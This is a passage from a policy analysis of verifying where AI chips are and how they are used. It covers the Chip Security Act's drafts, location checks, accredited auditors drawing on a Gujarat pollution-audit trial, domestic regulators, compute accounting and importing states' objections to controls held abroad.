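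The duty to notify BIS has changed between drafts. An earlier draft, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), required licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user or had been tampered with. A company that lost contact with a chip might have had nothing to report. Under the March 2026 text, lost contact could itself require a report, because companies would have to notify BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a "destination of concern", after a reasonable time for repairs. The June amendment keeps this idea but lets Commerce decide whether to impose the duty, and on whom.

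The newer wording is also narrower. Its destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo and any others that the Secretary names. If an owner moved chips from Singapore to Malaysia without permission, the 2025 draft would have required a report, but the June amendment would require one only if the Secretary had named Malaysia.

The June amendment states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". But it doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them, and the bill preserves the department's other enforcement powers, so a foreign buyer could still worry that Commerce might try to demand a kill switch under another law. The bill also wouldn't direct Commerce to demand hardware changes for location checks or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

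In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says they have no legal experience, compared the March 2026 text with the original. The table adds the June amendment.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Required within one year, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support them |
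| Reports to BIS | Exporters must report credible evidence of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require a report when a mechanism can't rule out diversion | Commerce may require such a report |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it identifies | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The revisions have mostly moved decisions from Congress to Commerce. The June amendment also lets the Secretary waive the requirements on several grounds, including an undue burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Under the same amendment, Commerce would have 210 days to assess the options and report to Congress before it proposed any rules, which answers the industry's objection that the technology is untested.

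Critics still fear that the checks could expand. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warned that a version of the bill had raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which might reveal what customers compute. The phrase does not appear in the June amendment, but Commerce would still have to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, which could revive the idea.

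### The defence bill in December 2026

Supporters attached the measure to the defence bill because Congress passes one nearly every year. The House approved its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). A few days earlier, Beijing had condemned the effort to add three sets of chip controls as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

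After Congress questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang in early December, criticism from both parties over the company's compliance with export law pushed lawmakers to back the package, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

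A defence bill that a senior House Republican released on 8 December includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House could vote on the bill that week, so chip tracking was close to becoming law, though negotiators may have changed the June wording. If the one-year deadline remains, the first mechanisms might not become compulsory until December 2027.

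### Who should report a missing chip

Even with a law in place, Commerce would have to decide who keeps track of each chip. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen in September 2026, treats this question separately from the choice of method. It recommends letting companies test their preferred methods first, after which BIS could make the best ones compulsory. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed replies to landmark servers currently meet CSET's standards.

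CSET recommends that one organisation be responsible for knowing where every chip should be and checking that it is there. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server builder, then to a distributor, a reseller and finally a data centre. If each exporter reports only its own sales, the server builder may know nothing about the last two transactions. The reseller knows about both, but if it is the smuggler, the system relies on it to report itself. A central organisation would keep tracking the chip after each sale.

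CSET names BIS, the chip designers and trusted third parties as candidates for this job. BIS could compare each alert with its licences and intelligence and open an investigation at once, but it has a small budget, and foreign customers would be sending their data straight to the US government. Chip designers already have the technical access, but they would be reporting on their own customers. A third party might avoid both conflicts, and CSET recommends that one certified by BIS run the servers. Whoever does the job will hold data on where the world's most valuable chips are, and spies and thieves would want to steal that data.

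The case for centralising is strong, since much of the opportunity for smuggling arises at resale. BIS doesn't have to run the central system, as long as it receives the alerts and can inspect the underlying records.

### Checks on foreign soil

BIS's legal authority extends abroad, but its inspectors have no general right to enter a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia, and the host government may object to their presence. Avellar and Grunewald accept that following chips through foreign companies' records may be impractical without formal agreements between governments. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a related criticism of the Chip Security Act, that it addresses a problem no longer governed by "clear, multilateral standards".

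An exporting government can use its control over supply to enforce checks. It can make access a condition of the export licence and refuse the next shipment to a buyer that blocks a check. This should work on a cloud company that wants new chips every year, but it will have little effect on a shell company that has already received the only shipment it wanted.

Some checks also don't require anyone to enter the building. One is checking a chip's location over a network. The June amendment tells Commerce to work out how its rules would apply in countries with strict data laws. Another is the random return request, described by Avellar and Grunewald. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. The disruption should be small,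 because data centres already swap out faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. But BIS would first need a registry of owners, and the embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

Replicas can still fool inspectors who get inside, as the Super Micro indictment alleges. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the credentials of the people they meet, test whether the machines work and look for altered labels. For stronger proof, inspectors could request an attestation from a powered-on chip, which an empty replica could not produce.

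Cost is another reason not to depend on physical inspections. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than location checks. CSET would still use inspections to follow up leads. That seems right, because a late reply from a chip is a reason to inspect it but does not prove that the chip was diverted.

### Money and discretion

The US government can now profit from some chip sales. In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China on condition that the government received 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December it approved the more powerful H200, again in exchange for payment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records. The government's share was 25 per cent. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026),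 an essay on Nvidia's business, argues that the first deal gave Washington a financial stake in sales it was supposed to restrict. The essay adds that the government's own AI plans depend on Nvidia, which will supply the chips for a 100,000-chip supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory.

These payments probably distort licensing more than the detection of smuggling. The government earns nothing from smuggled chips, so it still has a reason to look for them. But if BIS found that a licensed Chinese buyer had broken its conditions, acting on that finding could end sales that earn the government money. Chipmakers have the same conflict on a larger scale.

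The government can also change what counts as a violation. It approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee cited in CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Some were for companies that the Pentagon lists as allegedly backed by China's military. A verifier would have been correct to report all of those chips as compliant, because compliance means only that the chips are where current policy allows them to be.

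Officials may also use this discretion for purposes unrelated to smuggling, as critics said they did in the June 2026 export-control order against AI models from Anthropic, an American company. The order covered models rather than chips, but the same concern applies to giving BIS a live record of chip locations and users. A buyer might supply information to disprove smuggling, and officials could later use it to pressure that buyer in an unrelated dispute.

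Shepardson and Freifeld report that the December defence bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports. That would restrain the executive branch, but it would do little for foreign buyers, who have no say in either branch. It would do even less for China, which could not accept an American agency as sole judge of a treaty that also bound the United States.

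## Accredited private operators and auditors

BIS can punish smugglers but has few people to look for them. Nvidia has the people, but it would be reporting its own customers. A private organisation could do the checking instead, if BIS certified it and no chipmaker controlled it.

The practical argument for private auditors is that governments have too few inspectors. BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year on millions of controlled goods, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) describes a Commerce Department audit which found that officials were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. Private firms could use money from the chip trade to hire more inspectors as it grew. But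 Avellar and Grunewald noted in September 2026 that no system exists for accrediting such auditors. The case for them therefore rests on proposals and on experience in other industries.

### A certified operator for the servers

CSET would have its BIS-certified third party run only the landmark servers and the reporting servers that handle their results. BIS or the chip designer could still be responsible for reporting a missing chip.

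The reason is to avoid conflicts of interest. Unlike a chipmaker, a certified operator would lose no sales by exposing a large buyer.

The company-controlled process that the CAIS Action Fund describes would lack this separation, which matters most when evidence is ambiguous, such as a late reply. If the seller runs the servers, it decides whether to pursue a late reply, and nobody else may ever see the reply. An outside operator would have its own record of it.

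Like any outside verifier, the operator would still depend on Nvidia's certificates and firmware.

### Auditors that importers hire

Grunewald's proposal, written with Onni Aarne, also of IAPS, would create a market in inspections. BIS would accredit for-profit audit firms and approve each firm's audit plan. Importers of certain goods, such as AI chips, would have to hire one of these firms, which would visit data centres and report signs of diversion to BIS. BIS could make the audit a condition of an export licence. It could also encourage audits by waiving the licence for buyers who use an approved auditor.

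Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price. Each of the 840 inspections a year would cost about $3,000, which seems low for a visit to a foreign data centre, though Grunewald treats the figure as an upper bound. The 95 per cent estimate also assumes that the diverted chip is random, but smugglers can choose their sites and would presumably prefer the small ones that auditors visit less often.

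The scheme would need few officials. Grunewald estimates, with great uncertainty, that it would take three people two to five months to set up and six to fourteen people to run. Candidates for accreditation include the Big Four accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV, and new specialists. Grunewald also lists manufacturers, but accrediting a chipmaker would bring back the conflict of interest the scheme is supposed to remove.

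BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its approved plan, but Grunewald does not propose a penalty for missing a diversion. That is understandable, since few firms would accept liability for every fraud that fooled them, but it means an auditor could follow a weak plan, miss a diversion and avoid a penalty. The effectiveness of the audits would therefore depend heavily on the plans BIS approved.

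Avellar and Grunewald set out what accredited auditors could check. The ratings in the table are their own judgement of how reliably each check would detect a violation.

| Check | What the auditor would do | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Trace a random sample of chips from factory to data centre | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | Count chips and compare serial numbers | High | Staged replicas |
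| Fixed cameras | Watch the racks remotely | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Video walkthrough | Tell staff with a camera where to go and which racks to open | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Customer screening | Review whether the exporter investigated its buyers properly | Medium | Exporters may not flag the buyers that matter |
| Line of business | Compare a buyer's stated use with its company records | Low | Front companies |
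| Cloud usage | Review how much computing each cloud customer received | Medium | Customers can split work among providers |

The weakest checks rely on the buyer's word. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) makes this point about end-use certificates and letters of assurance. Both are customers' statements about themselves, and a smuggler will not disclose smuggling in them.

US rules already require one kind of outside check on AI chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales of the H200 and similar chips to China. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the exporter stated. The laboratory can test a sample that it chooses itself. It may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export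 except its fee.

The test covers performance, not where the chips go afterwards. The exporter still picks the laboratory, just as Grunewald's importer would hire its own auditor. An experiment in India shows what can happen when officially accredited auditors depend for work on the party they inspect.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The safeguards looked strict. Each audit team had four members with relevant degrees and needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike it off for inaccurate reports.

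But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to audits by private firms in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 240 plants stayed in the old system and 233, selected at random, followed new rules:

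- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

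Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' honesty under both sets of rules.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often only just within it. For particulates, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit when 59 per cent did, according to UChicago Urban Labs. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance, a drop of 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives seem to have mattered more than the choice of firm.

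About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could bribe an auditor on a fixed fee if there were no re-checks, and an auditor could still win future work by being lenient if assignment were not random.

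Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, written for one of the trial's funders, that many of the auditors with the best reputations in the old market had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. Accreditation had kept out unqualified auditors but did not stop low prices from driving out honest ones.

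The same report describes a second experiment, in which a random half of a larger group of plants received an average of 3.14 government inspections a year, against 1.39 for the rest. The regulator issued more warnings, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The estimate is imprecise, so the extra inspections may have had some effect. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that BIS could solve its problem just by sending more inspectors.

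### Applying the design to chips

BIS could easily assign auditors at random from a list of accredited firms. Duflo and colleagues thought the Gujarat regulator could make such assignments with Microsoft Excel. Random assignment would require changing Grunewald's proposal, because letting importers hire their own auditors repeats the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

Central payment for audits also looks feasible. BIS, or a fund it supervised, could charge American exporters when chips leave the United States, since they are easier to bill than foreign buyers. The charge would be about $2.50 per chip a year, based on Grunewald's figures. BIS might need new legal authority to collect it.

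Re-checks would need more staff, but a feasible number. Repeating 20 per cent of 840 inspections means 168 visits a year per million chips, about a ninth of the end-use checks that BIS makes now. Chips are also easier to re-check than a plant's emissions, which vary from day to day, because a chip can sign a fresh attestation with the same key. However, the Gujarat regulator was working on its own territory, while BIS would have to make entry for a second inspector a condition of the licence.

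Paying auditors for accuracy is harder when violations are rare. In Gujarat so many plants broke the rules that re-checks soon exposed a lazy auditor. But if only one data centre in fifty has lost chips, an auditor who reports that every site is in order without visiting any will be right 98 per cent of the time and earn the bonus.

Duflo and colleagues mention a possible test from economic theory, which is to put an extra $20 in a cash register and see whether the cashier reports it. They thought it might be impractical to test pollution auditors this way, since factories would have to pollute more. With chips, a similar test would be fairly cheap and harmless. BIS could arrange for a cooperative data centre to remove a few servers before an audit and see whether the auditor notices.

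The trial is also weaker evidence on fraud by the inspected party. It tested whether auditors would report what they measured, and most plants had no need to deceive an auditor they could choose, whereas chip smugglers do. The alleged Super Micro scheme involved not only the replica servers but also a defendant who posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during an inspection. Even an honest, well-paid auditor could have approved the replicas unless the audit plan required switching them on.

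A polluting plant can also change its behaviour more easily than a smuggler can. Many plants already had pollution controls they were not using. A smuggler who has sold chips in China probably can't get them back, so an audit can only discourage future diversions.

Each year, about 30 per cent of the Gujarat plants submitted no audit under either system, and many went unpunished. A shell company could exploit the same leniency, so BIS would have to treat a missing audit as a violation in itself.

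### When auditors are few or have something to sell

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Many inspection companies could count servers and compare serial numbers, but far fewer have the hardware-security engineers to check attestations or run a timing network.

A regulator that depends on two or three firms will find it hard to punish them. Under the H200 rule, for example, BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, but all exporters using that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. If no other laboratory were available, BIS would have to halt the trade or tolerate a bad one.

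More auditors would not help if they competed to please their clients. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work on credit ratings in which greater competition made the information worse. Commercial certificate authorities also take their fees from the websites they certify. If auditors were assigned at random, firms would compete for accreditation and accuracy bonuses instead. BIS would also have to stop auditors from selling consulting to the importers they inspect, or they could still profit from leniency. With those rules, auditors would be much more independent of their clients than the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the US aviation regulator were of Boeing.

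Checks on AI models show how such an industry can develop without these rules. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied proposals for licensed bodies that would assess whether AI systems meet set criteria, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They found that outside evaluations currently happen mostly when a developer volunteers or pays for one, and that the developer controls the terms either way. Some developers have limited what evaluators could see or demanded results in very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and tensions over publishing the findings soon followed. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations and so have a stake in the subject, but their account fits what happened in Gujarat.

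Kalkar and colleagues also found that standards and accrediting bodies for this work barely exist, and that legislation is piecemeal. California will designate verification organisations by 2028 but does not require anyone to use them. Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would have the Commerce Department license organisations to assess large developers every six months. If the bill passed, the department, which oversees BIS, would gain experience of accrediting auditors and could apply it to chips.

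Chip auditors would have an easier task than model auditors in one respect, because whether a particular chip is in a particular building has a definite answer. A model's safety, as Kalkar and colleagues stress, depends on how people use it. An inspection of chips can go out of date quickly, though, since they can be moved the next day.

Some likely operators also have a commercial interest in the rules. GeoComply sells location technology that runs on more than 200 million devices. The company and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, published *The Chip Security Act* (2026), which urges Congress to pass the bill and make location checks a core part of export controls. GeoComply would be an obvious bidder for the resulting work.

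Its explanation of the technology is mostly sound, but it states that nobody can make a chip seem closer to a server than it is. That is true of a limit based on the speed of light. But if a system uses ordinary internet speeds to estimate distance more precisely, smugglers can disguise a chip's location by using a faster private line, as Avellar and Grunewald describe. CSET, which does not sell such a system, concluded that the shortcomings of location checks had received too little attention. BIS should therefore get its technical advice from people who will not bid for the contract, and test each operator's system on chips whose locations it keeps secret.

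### An auditor under one government

Accreditation by BIS would make an auditor independent of Nvidia but not of the US government. Under the H200 rule, a laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, and BIS can disqualify it for any reason. If BIS applied the same rule to export auditors, it would exclude SGS (Swiss), Bureau Veritas (French) and TÜV (German).

This dependence is partly useful for export control, since BIS relies on the reports. But it also risks making auditors report too much. A firm that could lose its accreditation without explanation would find it hard to refuse if officials asked for a customer's commercial records as well as its chips' serial numbers. Foreign buyers would have reason to see the auditor as an arm of the US government.

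A local firm might be more welcome in a Malaysian data centre, and Avellar and Grunewald see value in auditors who know the local company records. But the local government could forbid the firm to pass on its findings. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept the US audit regulator from fully inspecting accounting firms in China that audited companies listed in New York. They allowed full inspections in 2022, when those companies faced removal from American stock exchanges.

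The problem is much smaller under domestic regulation, where the auditor, the data centre and the regulator all answer to the same courts. It would be severe in an agreement between the United States and China, because neither government could rely on a firm that the other could close. If each accredited its own auditors, two firms might inspect the same building and disagree, and neither government would have much reason to believe the other's auditor.

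## Domestic regulators checking chips on their own territory

The state where the chips run can give its inspectors a right to enter data centres, which BIS generally lacks abroad. It can also demand the operator's records, fine the operator and hear the operator's appeals in court. It has a good claim to set the rules, especially where voters can replace the government that wrote them. Even a state without free elections has authority on its own territory that foreign companies and agencies lack.

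A regulator could use these powers to check domestic companies' reports of large training runs. It could also check chips on behalf of a foreign exporter or treaty partner, which is harder because that party has to believe the result.

### What present laws ask for

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to a new state office, usually within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million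 for each later one. Large developers will pay the office's costs but, unlike the polluting plants in Gujarat, can't choose who checks them.

According to AGORA's *California SB 53*, the law provides for frameworks, risk assessments, transparency reports and a system for reporting incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari explains.

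None of these laws appears to require chip attestations. They rely on company documents and, in Illinois, on auditors, who might choose to look at chip evidence. An American reporting rule created by a 2023 executive order also relied on developers' own figures, according to Ansari. Another executive order revoked it in January 2025.

The duties in New York's law do not mention chips or cloud providers, and do not expressly require developers to report how much compute they used for training. A developer's transparency report must include details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but the developer itself determines whether it has passed 10^26 operations. If it passes that threshold and doesn't say so, the office may never find out.

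The office may be able to ask for more information without a new law. Large developers must file a disclosure statement at least every two years, with all the information the office requires. The office could try to demand training totals and chip evidence in that statement, though a developer might argue in court that the law doesn't allow this.

### What chip evidence would add

A regulator would need a running total of the computation used for each model, because the thresholds in California and New York include more than the first training run. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the California total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of adjusting a model after its main training. A model could therefore exceed the threshold months after its main training, on different chips in a different building.

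Today's attestations, which cover only a chip's identity and firmware, can't supply that total. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two useful additions: signed measurements of a job's size and signed evidence of which chips were connected. The connections matter because a large training run needs many chips that exchange data quickly. If a company reported a run on 5,000 chips but the evidence showed a cluster of 50,000, it would have to explain the difference.

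The H100 already has counters that track its operations. Ansari suggests adapting them for domestic regulation where operators cooperate. He considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat, because firmware can access them and engineers designed them for debugging. Purpose-built meters would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become common.

The existing counters may still be good enough to start with, because altering a counter is much harder to excuse than reporting a wrong number. New York's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a company that had tampered with its own counters could hardly use that defence.

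### Cloud providers as intermediaries

The regulator can get some of its evidence from cloud companies, which rent chips to many developers and already record how many each customer uses and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies check their customers on the regulator's behalf, much as banks look for money laundering.

Billing records are enough for a first estimate:

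C = N × P × t × u

The number of operations is C = N × P × t × u, where N is the number of chips, P the most operations each chip can perform in a second, t the time in seconds and u the share of that maximum the customer achieves. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), and each can perform 10^15 operations a second. Even at full use, the chips could perform only 3.9 × 10^25 operations, so the cloud company can rule out a run above 10^26 on them without looking at the customer's work. With 40,000 chips, the maximum would be 3.1 × 10^26, and the customer would reach about 10^26 at a third of full use, which is reason enough to question them.

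Customers can hardly falsify these billing records. Power use and network traffic can help show whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one. Heim and colleagues cite software that classified AI jobs with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But the researchers behind such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, and real customers might disguise theirs. Even without disguise, a 5 per cent error rate could lead regulators to pursue many innocent customers, so the cloud company should investigate suspicious results before reporting anyone. Heim and colleagues suggest that it report only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The government would then not receive a record of everyone's computing.

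A developer could also split its training among several cloud companies. If it rented 40,000 chips for 30 days from each of three companies in turn, each would see only a third of the computing. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the rate of computing as well as the total, because a high rate would show each company that the customer was working at the scale of a reportable run. The companies could also share limited information about such customers.

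A more serious weakness is that the cloud company and the developer may be the same firm or have close financial ties. Google trains models in its own data centres, Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI's success, and Amazon has one in Anthropic's. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases. They recommend extra outside scrutiny and suggest a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they suggest rules to keep cloud companies sufficiently independent of their customers.

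Chip evidence is most valuable when a developer owns its data centre, because the developer can write whatever records it likes but would find a signed measurement from an Nvidia chip harder to alter. When a developer rents from an independent cloud company, the bill is already good evidence because the developer can't change it. A regulator with limited money should therefore start with developers that own their data centres or have close ties to the owner. Google is especially hard to check because it also designs chips, so it could control the keys that sign their measurements. The regulator would need to inspect Google's data centres physically or use a meter that Google did not make.

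### Checking on behalf of someone abroad

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that cloud companies may be acceptable intermediaries at home, but rival states may have no intermediary they all trust. Such states have to decide how much to rely on each other's regulators.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a choice between direct and indirect verification. In direct verification, a state or an international body examines the inspected state's activities itself. In indirect verification, it relies on an intermediary, usually a domestic regulator. The report does not say which is better.

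Jurisdictional certification is a form of indirect verification in which an outside body assesses the national regulator, and the regulator oversees the companies. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards with national regulators. It would then certify states that had put the standards into law and could enforce them. In one version, states would license large training projects, the firms that run them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to account for every advanced chip they bought. Participating states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips.

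The proposal borrows from three industries.

| Industry | Who assesses the state | What can happen if it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The International Civil Aviation Organization audits its safety oversight and publishes the results | The US aviation regulator can ban its airlines from operating in the United States |
| Shipping | The International Maritime Organization audits its compliance with shipping standards | Foreign ports can detain its ships or turn them away |
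| Finance | The Financial Action Task Force assesses its laws against money laundering and how well they work | The task force can put it on a public "grey" or "black" list |

Audits by the aviation and shipping bodies matter because other states control access to airports and ports that everybody wants to use. The bodies do not punish anyone themselves. A country that exports AI chips has similar leverage. The United States could allow larger sales to Malaysia, for example, if Malaysia's regulator tracked the chips and passed regular audits. Heim and colleagues suggest a related arrangement for cloud computing, in which American providers would report to the allied government where a customer is based, and that government would share some of the information with Washington.

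Inspected states are likely to prefer indirect verification because it helps them protect secrets. A foreign inspector at a leading AI company might learn its algorithms and training methods. Trager and colleagues argue that this knowledge is less likely to spread if the home regulator does the inspecting. Small states that can't afford their own inspectors could ask the international organisation to check companies for them.

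Outside verifiers are likely to prefer direct verification because it provides "more reliable information", according to Harack and colleagues. A domestic regulator may want to protect a national champion, a company whose success its government treats as the country's own. It could warn the company before an inspection or accept a poor excuse for missing chips. Under a treaty, the government might have ordered the violation itself. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared his agency's work to the inspection of a lift and observed that a sign saying the building's owner had inspected it might be less credible.

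Aviation is also a weaker precedent than it looks. A state whose airlines crash loses passengers, often its own citizens, so it largely shares the goals of outside inspectors. With AI, a state might gain economically or militarily from a secret training run, which, unlike a crash, would leave no obvious physical evidence. Trager and colleagues accept that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation. Even in aviation, the United States supplements the international audits with its own assessments of foreign regulators.

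Chip evidence can reduce the room for favouritism. If the Malaysian regulator forwarded the original attestations from Nvidia chips, BIS could check the signatures itself. The regulator couldn't forge attestations because it doesn't have the keys. It could leave some out, but BIS might notice by comparing the attestations with export records. However, the originals would show the US government which chips each company had and what firmware they ran. Sending only a pass or fail result would keep that information private, but BIS would have to trust the regulator.

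As a reasonable compromise, the regulator could send a verdict on every chip and the original attestations for a random sample chosen by BIS. That could work for export control, where the main question is whether the chips are still in the country. It would be much less useful in a treaty with China that covered Chinese chips, because a Chinese company would hold the keys.

### Surveillance and abuse at home

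A domestic regulator belongs to the same state as the police and the tax office, so its own citizens may have more to fear from it than foreigners do. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use mechanisms in AI hardware to expand surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Governments already use technology companies in this way. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used a foreign-intelligence law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They also cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the intelligence services on request. Records of who is training which models would be an obvious target for similar demands, although neither example concerns chips.

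Operating licences would be even more dangerous. A government could refuse to renew the licence of a university or newspaper that had criticised it, or delay its decision. Courts may be too slow to prevent this. If a licence lasts a month and an appeal takes a year, the user loses the use of its computers long before a judge rules. Licences would therefore have to remain valid during an appeal, except perhaps in an emergency.

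One reply to the fear of surveillance is to build a regulator that learns only whether a company passed or failed. Harack and colleagues outline a system that could work roughly like this:

1. During training, hardware in the company's data centre produces commitments, short digital fingerprints that fix what happened without revealing it.
2. The company later sends encrypted records of the training to a separate, secure data centre, and the regulator sends its test.
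3. Computers there confirm that the records match the commitments, and then run the test.
4. Both sides receive the result, and the data centre deletes the records.

Industry and civil-society groups would help verify the secure data centre, so that companies would not have to rely on the regulator's promises. Petrie and Aarne want similar protections in FlexHEG. Its processor would check rules automatically without showing auditors a model's details, and it would accept new rules only if enough of the designated parties approved them.

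No existing system does all of this, though Harack and colleagues think existing hardware could come close. Their method is also not enough on its own for AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, as many AI agents now do.

A pass-or-fail result can reveal a lot if the regulator chooses the question. Asking whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations is fairly harmless, but the regulator could also ask whether the training data included a certain journalist's emails. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between about a million possibilities (2^20). Somebody else would therefore have to approve the tests and limit their number. This is difficult in the system Harack and colleagues describe, because it hides the tests from the company so that the company can't prepare for them. The groups that verify the data centre could perhaps read the tests in confidence.

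A company that failed the test would also need more than a one-word verdict to appeal. It could show a judge its own training records, along with the commitments that prove they are genuine. But the judge would also need to see the test, so the regulator could not keep it secret from the court.

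## Importing states' objections to controls held abroad

Even if Malaysia's own regulator checked the chips in Malaysian data centres, American companies would still hold the chips' keys. Importing states have reason to object. They believe a country that has bought a machine and runs it on its own territory should decide what it does and who may inspect it. They fear that a foreign power could disable the chips, learn about sensitive work, change the rules after the sale or apply its own law in their territory. The table shows the basis for each fear.

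| Fear | Key or power behind it | Location check | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Licence key, firmware signing key | Only if the chip must pass the check to run | The issuer can refuse to renew |
| Spying | Landmark server, verifier's access to evidence, firmware signing key | Shows roughly where chips are | Shows which chips are in use, and perhaps how much |
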